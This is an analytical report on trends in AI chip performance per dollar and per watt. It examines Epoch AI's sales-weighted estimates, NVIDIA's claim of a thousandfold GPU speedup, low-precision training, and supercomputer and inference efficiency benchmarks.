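TPP probably undervalues the H20 as well. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the H20 is highly competitive per dollar for some kinds of inference (running finished models). The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates, and NVIDIA mainly reduced the H20's calculation speed.

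Profit margins have a larger effect on the level of the average. NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei sell to outside customers, so their prices include their profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and for these Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price. Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's speed and costs Amazon around $4,000, less than a sixth of the H100's price. It therefore delivers far more performance per dollar than any NVIDIA chip, although nobody outside Amazon could buy it at that price.

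Most of the TPU v6e's advantage over the GB200 in performance per dollar comes from Broadcom charging a smaller markup than NVIDIA. The v6e delivers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price, but only about 1.5 times as much per dollar of production cost. Epoch AI estimates that the v6e costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. It estimates that NVIDIA's B200, which is nearly the same GPU as the one in the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make, compared with a price of roughly $37,000 for the GB200.

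Counting only NVIDIA's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 gives a growth rate of 48% a year, close to the rate for all chips. The rates are similar because custom chips raised the average at both ends of the period. With all chips included, the average is 22% higher in the first quarter of 2023 and 9% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than with these NVIDIA chips alone.

That could change in later data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. More spending on TPUs at Google's price would raise the average even if no chip got better. But Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says future costs will reflect what all buyers pay, so the same TPU will then appear to deliver less performance per dollar than it did in 2025.

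### The GB300 at 4 and at 8 bits

The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter, so its rating matters more than any other chip's. Epoch AI uses each chip's highest TPP in any format, but most chips have about the same TPP in every format, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

The GB300 is an exception to this pattern because halving the bits from FP8 to FP4 makes it three times as fast, while the earlier Blackwell GPU becomes only twice as fast. NVIDIA lists the GB300's generation, Blackwell Ultra, at 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 15,000 in FP4, without sparsity.

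| Chip | FP8 speed, TFLOP/s | FP4 speed, TFLOP/s | TPP from FP8 | TPP from FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Epoch AI's definition implies a TPP of 60,000 for the GB300, and its data confirm this. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 and costs $26,000, which gives 0.61 TPP per dollar. The GB300 gives 2.33 times as much, or 1.42 TPP per dollar. With a TPP of 60,000, its price would be about $42,000, within the range of $38,000 to $49,000 that Epoch AI considers plausible. With a TPP of 40,000, its price would be $28,000, far less than the older GB200's.

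Rating the GB300 at 8 bits cuts its performance per dollar by a third. This lowers its contribution to the average for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 1.24 to 0.83, and the average itself from 2.32 to 1.91.

| Quarter | GB300's share of spending | Average, as published | Average, GB300 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 22% | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Q3 2025 | 46% | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Q4 2025 | 53% | 2.32 | 1.91 |

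The other nine quarters don't change. The slope of the line falls from 0.399 to 0.339, and the yearly rate from 49% to 40%. At 8 bits, the GB300 also offers less performance per dollar than the GB200 (1.55 against 1.76), but it has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192 and computes part of the attention step in language models up to twice as fast.

The better rating depends on how buyers use the chip. IFP argues that TPP can mislead in comparisons of Hopper with Blackwell, because many programs cannot use FP4 in place of FP8. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the extra FP4 speed to train models, and had begun using it for only part of their inference work.

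IFP estimates that the H200 has about 70% of the performance per dollar of the B300, the GPU in the GB300, when both run in FP8. Epoch AI's data give 43% as published, but rating the GB300 at 8 bits raises this to 64%, which is much closer to IFP's estimate.

Measured training speed also supports this. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that a system with 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs trained a benchmark model with 405 billion parameters in 64.6 minutes using FP4. This was 1.9 times as fast as an earlier result in FP8, although the chip's peak speed in FP4 is three times its peak speed in FP8. Since TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one, a speedup of 1.9 gives the chip a TPP of about 38,000, slightly below its FP8 figure.

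A company that runs its models entirely in FP4 would get the full benefit, and more companies may do so as the format spreads. For 2025, though, 40% is probably closer to what most buyers could use. Counting computing power at 8 bits would also match Epoch AI's own sales database.

The same issue affects a longer comparison. Epoch AI calls the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. At 8 bits, the gain is about 25-fold, or 43% a year. The 49% rate matches the sales-weighted rate only by coincidence, because the nine years include the V100's one-time jump.

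From the H100 to the GB300, 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold and the price rose 1.4-fold, using the H100's 2023 price. Speed per dollar therefore rose 1.8-fold in a little over two and a half years, or about 25% a year before adjusting for inflation. That is close to the rate for NVIDIA's flagship GPUs since the V100. A sales-weighted average can grow faster for a few years, because in early 2023 a fifth of spending still went to the older A100.

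### Endpoints and prices

The table gives the yearly rate after other changes to the calculation. Every version uses Epoch AI's quarterly data and keeps the amounts spent on the remaining chips fixed.

| Change | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| First and last quarters only | 40% |
| First quarter left out | 57% |
| GB300 at 8 bits | 40% |
| GB300 at 8 bits, first and last quarters only | 31% |
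| H100 at $27,000 in 2023 | 45% |
| H100 at $35,000 in 2023 | 55% |
| GB300 at $38,000 | 52% |
| GB300 at $49,000 | 46% |

The average grew 2.54-fold in the 2.75 years between the first and last quarters, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the six quarters from mid-2023 to the end of 2024 lie below it and pull its middle down, while the high values in 2025 pull its end up.

But the lower figure depends heavily on the first quarter, when cheap TPUs made up an unusually large share of a small market. Buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in that quarter, compared with $60 billion in the final quarter. The gain from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 is 48% a year. So the endpoint test weakens the estimate less than it seems to, though it shows that a single quarter can change the result by eight percentage points.

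The price ranges in the table are Epoch AI's own. Prices for the H100 in 2023 are especially uncertain because buyers were competing for too few chips. The sales figures are also uncertain. Most of their intervals span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI has revised them substantially. In March 2026, for example, it cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. Because Trainium2 accounts for so little of the spending, restoring the old number would raise the fitted rate by less than two percentage points. Weighting by spending makes the estimate much more sensitive to mistakes about the H100 and the GB300 than to mistakes about minor chips.

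### Why twelve quarters count for fewer

Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% comes from bootstrap resampling. Epoch AI doesn't say what it resampled, but it probably drew quarters at random and treated them as independent, because the usual formula for twelve independent points gives almost the same interval, 36% to 64%.

Neighboring quarters tend to fall on the same side of the line. The first two lie above it, the next six below it and the last four above it again. If the deviations were independent, they would switch sides much more often. They are related because the same few chips, at the same assumed prices, dominate several quarters in a row. Epoch AI also spreads some yearly and fiscal-quarter figures over calendar quarters, so neighboring values are partly based on the same figure.

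Suppose a survey asks twelve people about a restaurant, but they ate there in three groups, each sharing a table. Their twelve answers reflect little more than three separate experiences. A bootstrap that resamples the answers individually treats each one as a separate visit, so its interval is too narrow.

The correlation between the deviations of neighboring quarters is about 0.65. If it falls to 0.65² for quarters two apart, 0.65³ for quarters three apart and so on, the variance of the slope is about 2.4 times as large as it would be for independent quarters. The twelve quarters then carry about as much information as five independent ones. The standard error is about 1.6 (√2.4) times as large, and the 90% interval for the growth rate widens to roughly 29% to 72% a year.

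Even this interval is probably too narrow, because a fitted line absorbs some of the correlation and makes it look weaker than it is. It also leaves out errors that several quarters share, such as a rating for the GB300 that is too high.

More quarters of data would improve the estimate mainly by covering more changes of generation. The data include only one nearly complete change, from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch AI ended the series before 2026 because its sales estimates for that year were incomplete. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, has since begun shipping, but Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of July 2026. If the average stayed flat for the first three quarters of 2026, as it nearly did before Blackwell, the fitted rate would fall from 49% to 44%.

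## NVIDIA's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years

The fastest published rate of progress comes from NVIDIA. At the COMPUTEX trade show in June 2024, Jensen Huang said the company's GPUs had become 1,000 times as fast at AI calculations in eight years, which is about 139% a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure compares a 16-bit speed from 2016 with a 4-bit speed from 2024 that also assumes sparsity. At the same precision and without sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and the gains per watt and per dollar are much smaller.

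### The versions of Huang's law

Huang first spoke of a "new law" at an NVIDIA conference in 2018, according to the newsletter The Chip Letter. He said GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law. The usual form of Moore's law, doubling every two years, gives less than sixfold over that period. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on NVIDIA's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum then coined the name "Huang's law".

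Later versions compare peak speeds. NVIDIA slides for the 2021 MLSys conference show a 317-fold gain from the K20X of 2012 to the A100. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, extended the series to the H100, and his *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended it to the B200. At COMPUTEX, Huang gave figures of 19 TFLOP/s for the P100's generation and 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell, according to IoT World Today's *Nvidia CEO Next Wave of AI Highlights Advances in Robotics*.

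| Version | Comparison | Gain | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2018 | Molecular dynamics | 25× | 5 | 90% |
| NVIDIA slides, 2021 | K20X to A100 | 317× | 8 | 105% |
| Dally, 2023 | K20X to H100 | 1,000× | 10 | 100% |
| Huang, 2024 | P100 to B200 | 1,053× | 8 | 139% |
| Dally, 2024 | K20X to B200 | 5,000× | 12 | 103% |

Huang's COMPUTEX version shows faster improvement than the others because it starts in 2016, which leaves out the previous four years, when speed rose only 5.4-fold from the K20X to the P100. It also starts from the slower PCIe version of the P100. Starting from the SXM module would make the gain 943-fold.

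### Dally's breakdown

Dally splits the gains since 2012 into factors that multiply to roughly the stated totals.

| Source of the gain | To the H100 (2023) | To the B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The factor for number formats is larger than the reduction in bits. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explains that a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore counts as 16×. He credits the last step, to 4 bits, with "almost" another factor of four, but his total of 32× includes only a factor of two for that step.

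"Complex instructions" are mainly the ones that run tensor cores. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules, while a single multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, uses 1.5. A tensor core instruction does 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. Energy per operation therefore falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold improvement that is close to the 12.5-fold gain Dally gives for complex instructions.

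Better manufacturing contributed little to the gain. Dally credits it with only a threefold improvement, although the process names went from 28 to 4 nanometers, which suggests sevenfold.

The split depends partly on how the gain from number formats is measured. In its report on the 2023 talk, The Next Platform assigned only 4× to number formats and 100× to architecture, with the same total. It counted the reduction in bits, while Dally counted the savings in multiplication energy. For someone deciding whether to use FP4 on a B200, the relevant figure is FP4's fourfold speedup over FP16 on that chip.

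### How well models work in 8 and 4 bits

The best argument for Huang's figure is that developers do move to smaller formats. If a model answers equally well in 4 bits, its users have no reason to care that the P100 needed 16. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) says that lower precision need not substantially hurt language models.

The argument largely holds for 8-bit precision. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes FP8 training as widely adopted. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* says Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A were reportedly trained in FP8.

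Training in 4 bits now works at large scale too, with some of the computation done in higher precision. For its 2025 paper, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using NVFP4, a format in which every 16 numbers share a scale factor. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a model trained in FP8. Its average coding score was 56.7%, against 59.5% for the FP8 model, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is due to noise in the tests.

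NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much using 4 bits increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, the team copied the model at three points during training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The loss was on average less than 0.4% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16. This is a useful check, but the difference might have been larger if a model had been trained in BF16 from the start.

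Neither model was trained entirely in 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept the final 15% of its layers and several other parts in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that when all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model were in NVFP4, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens, even with the paper's best recipe. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the same recipe finished a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training.

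A small rise in loss can also be expressed as the extra computation needed to reverse it. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD, 2026) reports training a 20-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, simulated on older chips. The model needed 5% more training steps than in BF16 to reach the same loss, or 20% more without a technique that stops weights from flipping between neighboring values. A fourfold increase in speed would easily outweigh either figure. The larger shortfall is in speed, since NVIDIA's own test found training only 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16.

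Trained models often keep most of their quality in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions on a range of benchmarks, and nearly all the scores differ by less than two percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 51.3%. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, from 24.4% to 22.1%.

Results are worse when developers simply round an existing model's numbers. In *VR-SparseQuant*, Khaki, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to a 4-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest fell from 87.8% to 58.9%. A better rounding method raised it to 80%. The contest has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but a 29-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

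Many models described as 4-bit don't use a chip's full FP4 speed, which requires both the weights (the model's stored numbers) and the activations (the numbers it computes along the way) to be 4-bit. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) examines gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release, which all contain many "expert" subnetworks. Their developers put mainly the experts' weights in 4 bits and kept most other parts in higher precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses 4-bit activations, but only in one part of the attention mechanism. Smaller weights save memory and speed up text generation, but Huang's comparison is of arithmetic speed.

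The case for counting sparsity is weaker. Merritt writes that sparsity simplifies models without compromising accuracy, and Dally describes retraining a model after removing half its weights so that the remaining ones compensate. *SlideSparse* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 language models, judged the pattern "too aggressive", and preferred to remove only a quarter of the weights. NVIDIA's hardware gives no speedup for that milder pattern.

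Even where the required pattern of zeros is acceptable, sparsity can at most double speed, and *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) notes that measurements on Hopper chips fall below that limit. In FP4, Blackwell also requires the zeros to come in adjacent pairs. On NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, Khaki and colleagues used sparsity to recover accuracy lost in FP4. They split each set of activations into two sparse parts, which uses up the potential doubling in speed.

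### Removing the gains one at a time

The table starts with Huang's figures and removes the gains from fewer bits and sparsity. It then replaces the P100 card with the SXM module, because the power and price figures below are for modules.

| Step | Remaining gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's figures (20,000 ÷ 19) | 1,053× | 139% |
| Equal number of bits (÷ 4) | 263× | 101% |
| No sparsity (÷ 2) | 132× | 84% |
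| P100 module at 21.2 TFLOP/s | 118× | 82% |

The B200 also consists of two dies. Dally said that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling them one GPU, and that the 5,000-fold gain since 2012 is really 2,500-fold. Halving the 118-fold gain gives a 59-fold gain per die, or 66% a year.

Combining that halving with a division by power or price would count the second die twice, because a B200's power and price already cover both dies. The next table therefore divides the 118-fold gain by the increase in power and, separately, by the increase in price. The P100 module is rated at 300 watts and the B200 at about 1,000. The Next Platform puts the P100 module at around $5,000 and Blackwell at $35,000 to $40,000, a 7.5-fold increase. But Microway quoted $9,428 for the module in 2016, which would make the increase only fourfold.

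| Measure | Gain, equal bits | Yearly rate | Gain if FP4 replaces FP16 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per watt | 35× | 56% | 141× | 86% |
| Per dollar, P100 at $9,428 | 30× | 53% | 119× | 82% |
| Per dollar, P100 at $5,000 | 16× | 41% | 63× | 68% |

The right-hand columns apply to a user whose model runs entirely in FP4 with no loss of quality, but without sparsity. For that user, progress was very fast, but still far from a thousandfold per watt or per dollar. Huang himself said in the same talk that the energy needed for GPT-4 had fallen 350-fold, about a third of the gain in speed.

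The 56% rate per watt is consistent with the direct FP16 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, who found a 32-fold gain (54% a year). Dally's slides put the efficiency gain since 2012 at 1,250-fold. Dividing that by eight for the move from 32 to 4 bits and by two for sparsity leaves a 78-fold gain over this longer period of 12 years, a lower rate of 44% a year.

Even at equal precision, the gain since the P100 includes the one-time jump from tensor cores. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit tensor speed grew only 51% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues call Huang's law an inflated estimate, nearly double the 69% a year they found for top GPUs in FP16. Sparsity and the change of formats explain most of that gap, and starting from the P100 explains much of the rest.

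### Little room below 4 bits

Halving the number format twice, from 16 bits to 4, multiplied speed by four, which contributed a factor of about 1.19 a year to Huang's rate. Two more halvings would reach one bit, the smallest possible format. If each again doubled the speed, the further gain would be fourfold. Extending the 139% rate for another 16 years in the same way would require formats with a quarter of a bit per number.

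The practical limit may come earlier. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign, and a 2-bit format can represent only four values. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, including its scale factors. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits, so it would reduce memory use by a factor of 1.8 instead of two.

Lower precision can also require a larger model or more training to reach the same quality, which offsets some of the savings. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates that the best balance of cost and performance lies between 4 and 8 bits. *Quartet* (2025) finds that 4-bit training may have been the best choice for popular models such as Llama 3. *QuEST* (2025) shows that training with 1-bit weights and activations can be stable, but still finds 4 bits close to optimal for realistic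 amounts of data.

Some evidence supports using fewer than 4 bits. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that models with 2- or 3-bit weights often offered a better trade-off between size and accuracy than 4-bit ones, while 1-bit weights lost much accuracy. Smaller weights would mainly save memory, because faster arithmetic would also require activations with fewer bits, and activations are harder to compress.

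Dally is more optimistic and expects formats to shrink to "quite a bit less than four bits". He says even one bit is not a strict limit, because arithmetic coding can give common values such short codes that the average falls below one bit. But a chip would presumably have to decode those values before multiplying them, so the technique would reduce storage and data movement more than arithmetic. Dally says the step after FP4 will be harder than the earlier ones, but he still sees room for several doublings.

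## Efficiency of whole systems and on real workloads

Chips need memory, network links and cooling around them to do useful work. In the leading AI supercomputers, performance per dollar grew about 30% a year and performance per watt about 34% a year from 2019 to 2025, close to the rates for NVIDIA's flagship chips since the V100. The cost and energy of running trained models have fallen much faster on the newest systems, sometimes more than tenfold in one generation, because these systems also store, fetch and exchange data faster.

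### Supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on more than 500 systems. They included systems that had chips suited to training large models, were located on a single campus and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they began operating. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating.

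| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

Performance here is the sum of the chips' dense peak speeds, so the study does not show how fast the machines ran real programs. The cost and power figures do cover the whole system. Cost includes CPUs and network switches but not the building, and power includes cooling and power conversion losses.

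Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If the errors in the two rates were independent, the published intervals would imply a range of roughly 1.19 to 1.45. The real range is probably narrower, because both rates come from the same systems.

The same division seems to fail for power, since 2.5 / 2.0 is only 1.25, and rounding can't explain the whole gap to 1.34. This is probably because 2.0 is slightly too high. In one heading, Pilz and colleagues give a doubling time of 13 months for power, or growth of 1.9 times a year. The interval of 1.6–2.2 also suggests a lower figure. A line fitted to logarithms normally has an interval that extends by the same factor in both directions, so its center should be √(1.6 × 2.2), or 1.88. Dividing 2.5 by 1.88 gives 1.33.

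The 34% gain per watt each year is below the widely quoted 40% for leading chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, nearly all of it came from better chips, because cooling and power conversion were already efficient and improved by less than 5% a year. Removing 5% for cooling and power conversion leaves about 28% a year for the hardware, almost the same as the 27% for 16-bit arithmetic from the V100 to the B200. Neither rate includes the V100's large gain over earlier chips, because the leading systems started with V100s before moving to A100s and then H100s.

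This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the power and cost figures are estimates based on chip data. The researchers estimated unpublished power figures from the number and type of chips in each system, assuming that chips use a fixed share of the equipment's power. Under that assumption, a more efficient CPU or switch cannot affect the trend. They estimated missing costs from chip prices and expect 90% of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

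Comparing the leading systems at the start and end of the period gives much lower rates. Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, had 27,648 V100s, needed 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s, needed an estimated 300 megawatts and cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus had 57 times Summit's peak speed, but needed 23 times the power and cost 35 times as much. Peak speed therefore rose only 16% a year per watt and 8% a year per dollar.

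Summit's low price explains much of the difference per dollar. The whole machine cost about $7,200 per GPU, less than half of the $18,700 that Stanford HAI's data imply for a V100 and its share of an NVIDIA server. Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts. Companies have since taken over most of the top positions, and the researchers had to estimate the cost of many of their systems from public prices. That shift probably makes costs appear to have grown faster than they did. If so, the true gain per dollar is somewhat more than 1.3 times a year.

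### Rated and measured power

Colossus needs about 1,500 watts for each GPU, though an H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI has estimated that GPUs draw about 40% of the power in AI data centers. The rest goes to CPUs, memory, network equipment, power conversion and cooling. At that share, an H100 rated at 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt delivers a peak of less than 0.6 TFLOP/s per watt of the facility's power.

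This share affects the growth rate of efficiency only if it changes. If the GPUs' energy per operation halved and the rest of the building's stayed the same, the total would fall from 100 to 80, and efficiency would rise by 25% instead of doubling. System efficiency has grown as fast as chip efficiency because each server now does far more operations, which spreads the power of its other parts over more work.

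Equipment also draws less than its rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from a cloud company's training runs. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs' ratings make up 5.6 kilowatts. Even heavy training workloads drew no more than 76% of the server's rating on average, or about 7.8 kilowatts.

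Many estimates of the energy used in training multiply rated power by running time. Newkirk and colleagues found that this method was off by 27% to 37%. Their own model, which predicts power from the number of operations the server performs, had an average error of 11.4%.

Chips run further below their peak speed than below their rated power. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs average 40% of peak speed. A server running at that speed and drawing 76% of its rated power does about half as many operations per joule as its datasheet figures would give (0.40 / 0.76 = 0.53).

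If servers drew 90% of their rated power eight years ago and draw 76% now, a measured gain of 30% a year would really be about 33%. Measurements from one generation of servers cannot show whether the share fell like this, but the correction would be small. Changes in the share of peak speed that chips reach can matter much more, especially when models generate text.

### Memory limits

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a directory from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's memory bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is about 140 billion operations, which the H100 could do in 0.07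 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak, so with a single user its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving many users together makes better use of the chip, because it can read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading with about 300 users. But each conversation has its own cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip rereads for every token. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other software, build up very long conversations. Their caches fill the memory, and reading them takes up much of its bandwidth.

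For such work, peak speed overstates long-run progress because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, as the MIT study found. But the gap has not widened in every generation. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, at 8 terabytes a second, and 2.3 times its 16-bit speed.

Chips can also get faster on real workloads without any increase in peak speed. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and the same peak number of operations per second, but its memory is larger (141 gigabytes instead of 80) and 1.4 times as fast. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the investment firm Wing, the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

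### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI addressed this problem in November 2026 with the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once, relative to a GB300. The index takes into account a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the model workload has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

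The index shows a much larger gain than peak speed does. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a commentary on the new benchmarks, puts the GB300 at about 25 times the H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the H200, and the two ratios together imply that the H200 can serve about three times as many requests as the H100, even though both chips have the same arithmetic units.

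Memory size can explain a gap like that. If the model's weights occupy 50 gigabytes on each chip, an H100 has 30 gigabytes left for conversations and an H200 has 91, about three times as much. The factor of 25 therefore depends on the workload. The H100 would compare much better with short conversations, or with a model that left more of the H100's memory free.

Links between chips also matter. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 directly connected GPUs, has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity per GPU of a server with eight B300s, even though the GPUs use the same silicon. In models built from expert subnetworks, each token uses only a few experts. Spreading the experts over 72 GPUs reduces the memory they take up on each one and lets each reading of an expert's weights serve more users. A smaller group of GPUs can do this only to a limited extent.

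The factor of 25 becomes a 15-fold gain per dollar at the prices in Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate, about $42,000 for the GB300 and $26,000 for the H100. If an H200 cost as much as an H100, the gain from the H200 would be fivefold. The gain in 8-bit speed per dollar is only about 1.5-fold.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of agents' requests that all AI chips sold to date could serve grew 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak speed in 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6 times. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures a gain in efficiency. Dividing the first by the second shows that each unit of peak speed in the world's stock of AI chips could serve 1.8 times as many requests as a year before.

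Blackwell chips account for that increase. By mid-2026 they provided 73% of the modeled inference capacity but only 50% of the peak speed, so they had 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak speed as the other chips in the stock. Another change of that size is unlikely soon. The GB300's successor, the VR200 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, is rated 2.2 times as high per GPU in the index.

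All these figures come from a model of the hardware that assumes software uses it well. When Epoch AI checked the index against the large open model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the comparisons still hold. But developers have had longer to tune software for Hopper, so Hopper chips may come closer to their predicted throughput, and the real gain would then be smaller.

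### Tests at the same response speed

Benchmarks can test this directly, but a fair comparison has to fix both the model and the speed each user gets. A system that serves more people at once produces more tokens in total but fewer for each person. In MLPerf Endpoints, a test of how well systems serve AI agents, Vera Rubin produced 804 tokens a second with five requests at once, or 161 per request, according to Nexithon Technologies. With 1,536 requests, the same chip generation produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but only 32 per request.

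SemiAnalysis's InferenceX project continuously tests chips at many response speeds. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) extended the tests to Blackwell racks. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, these racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper systems, depending on the response speed. The H100s in one of the comparisons used FP8, so if the Blackwell chips used FP4, part of their advantage came from the smaller number format.

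Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can support per megawatt of measured power. With the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, a GB300 system supports 61,400 agents per megawatt and an H200 system 2,600, according to a table published by Wccftech. Per GPU, they support 57.5 and 1.4 agents. The GB300 system thus draws about 1.7 times as much power per GPU, so its 41-fold gain per GPU becomes a 24-fold gain per megawatt. NVIDIA describes the result as a gain of up to 20 times.

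For the newest generation, NVIDIA (2026) compares systems running Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens a second. Its GB300 system produced 2,210 tokens a second with 60 kilowatts, and its Vera Rubin system produced 41,414 with 100.9 kilowatts. The kilowatt figures are the power set aside for each system, not measured consumption, and the Vera Rubin result was still provisional when NVIDIA published it.

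| Change of hardware | Model or task | Gain per dollar or watt | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell racks | Large models, several response speeds | 9.7–65× tokens per dollar | – |
| H200 to GB300 | Coding agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24× agents per megawatt | 41× |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens/s per user | 11× throughput per kilowatt | 28× |

The gain in the last row is much larger than the modeled gain of 2.2 times per GPU, probably in large part because of the response speed chosen. At 50 tokens a second, the GB300 system handled 48 requests on 48 GPUs, while the Vera Rubin system handled 1,024 on 32. As a system approaches its fastest possible response speed, the number of users it can serve falls toward zero, so any newer system running well below its own limit looks many times better. With a lower speed requirement, the GB300 could probably have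 served many more users.

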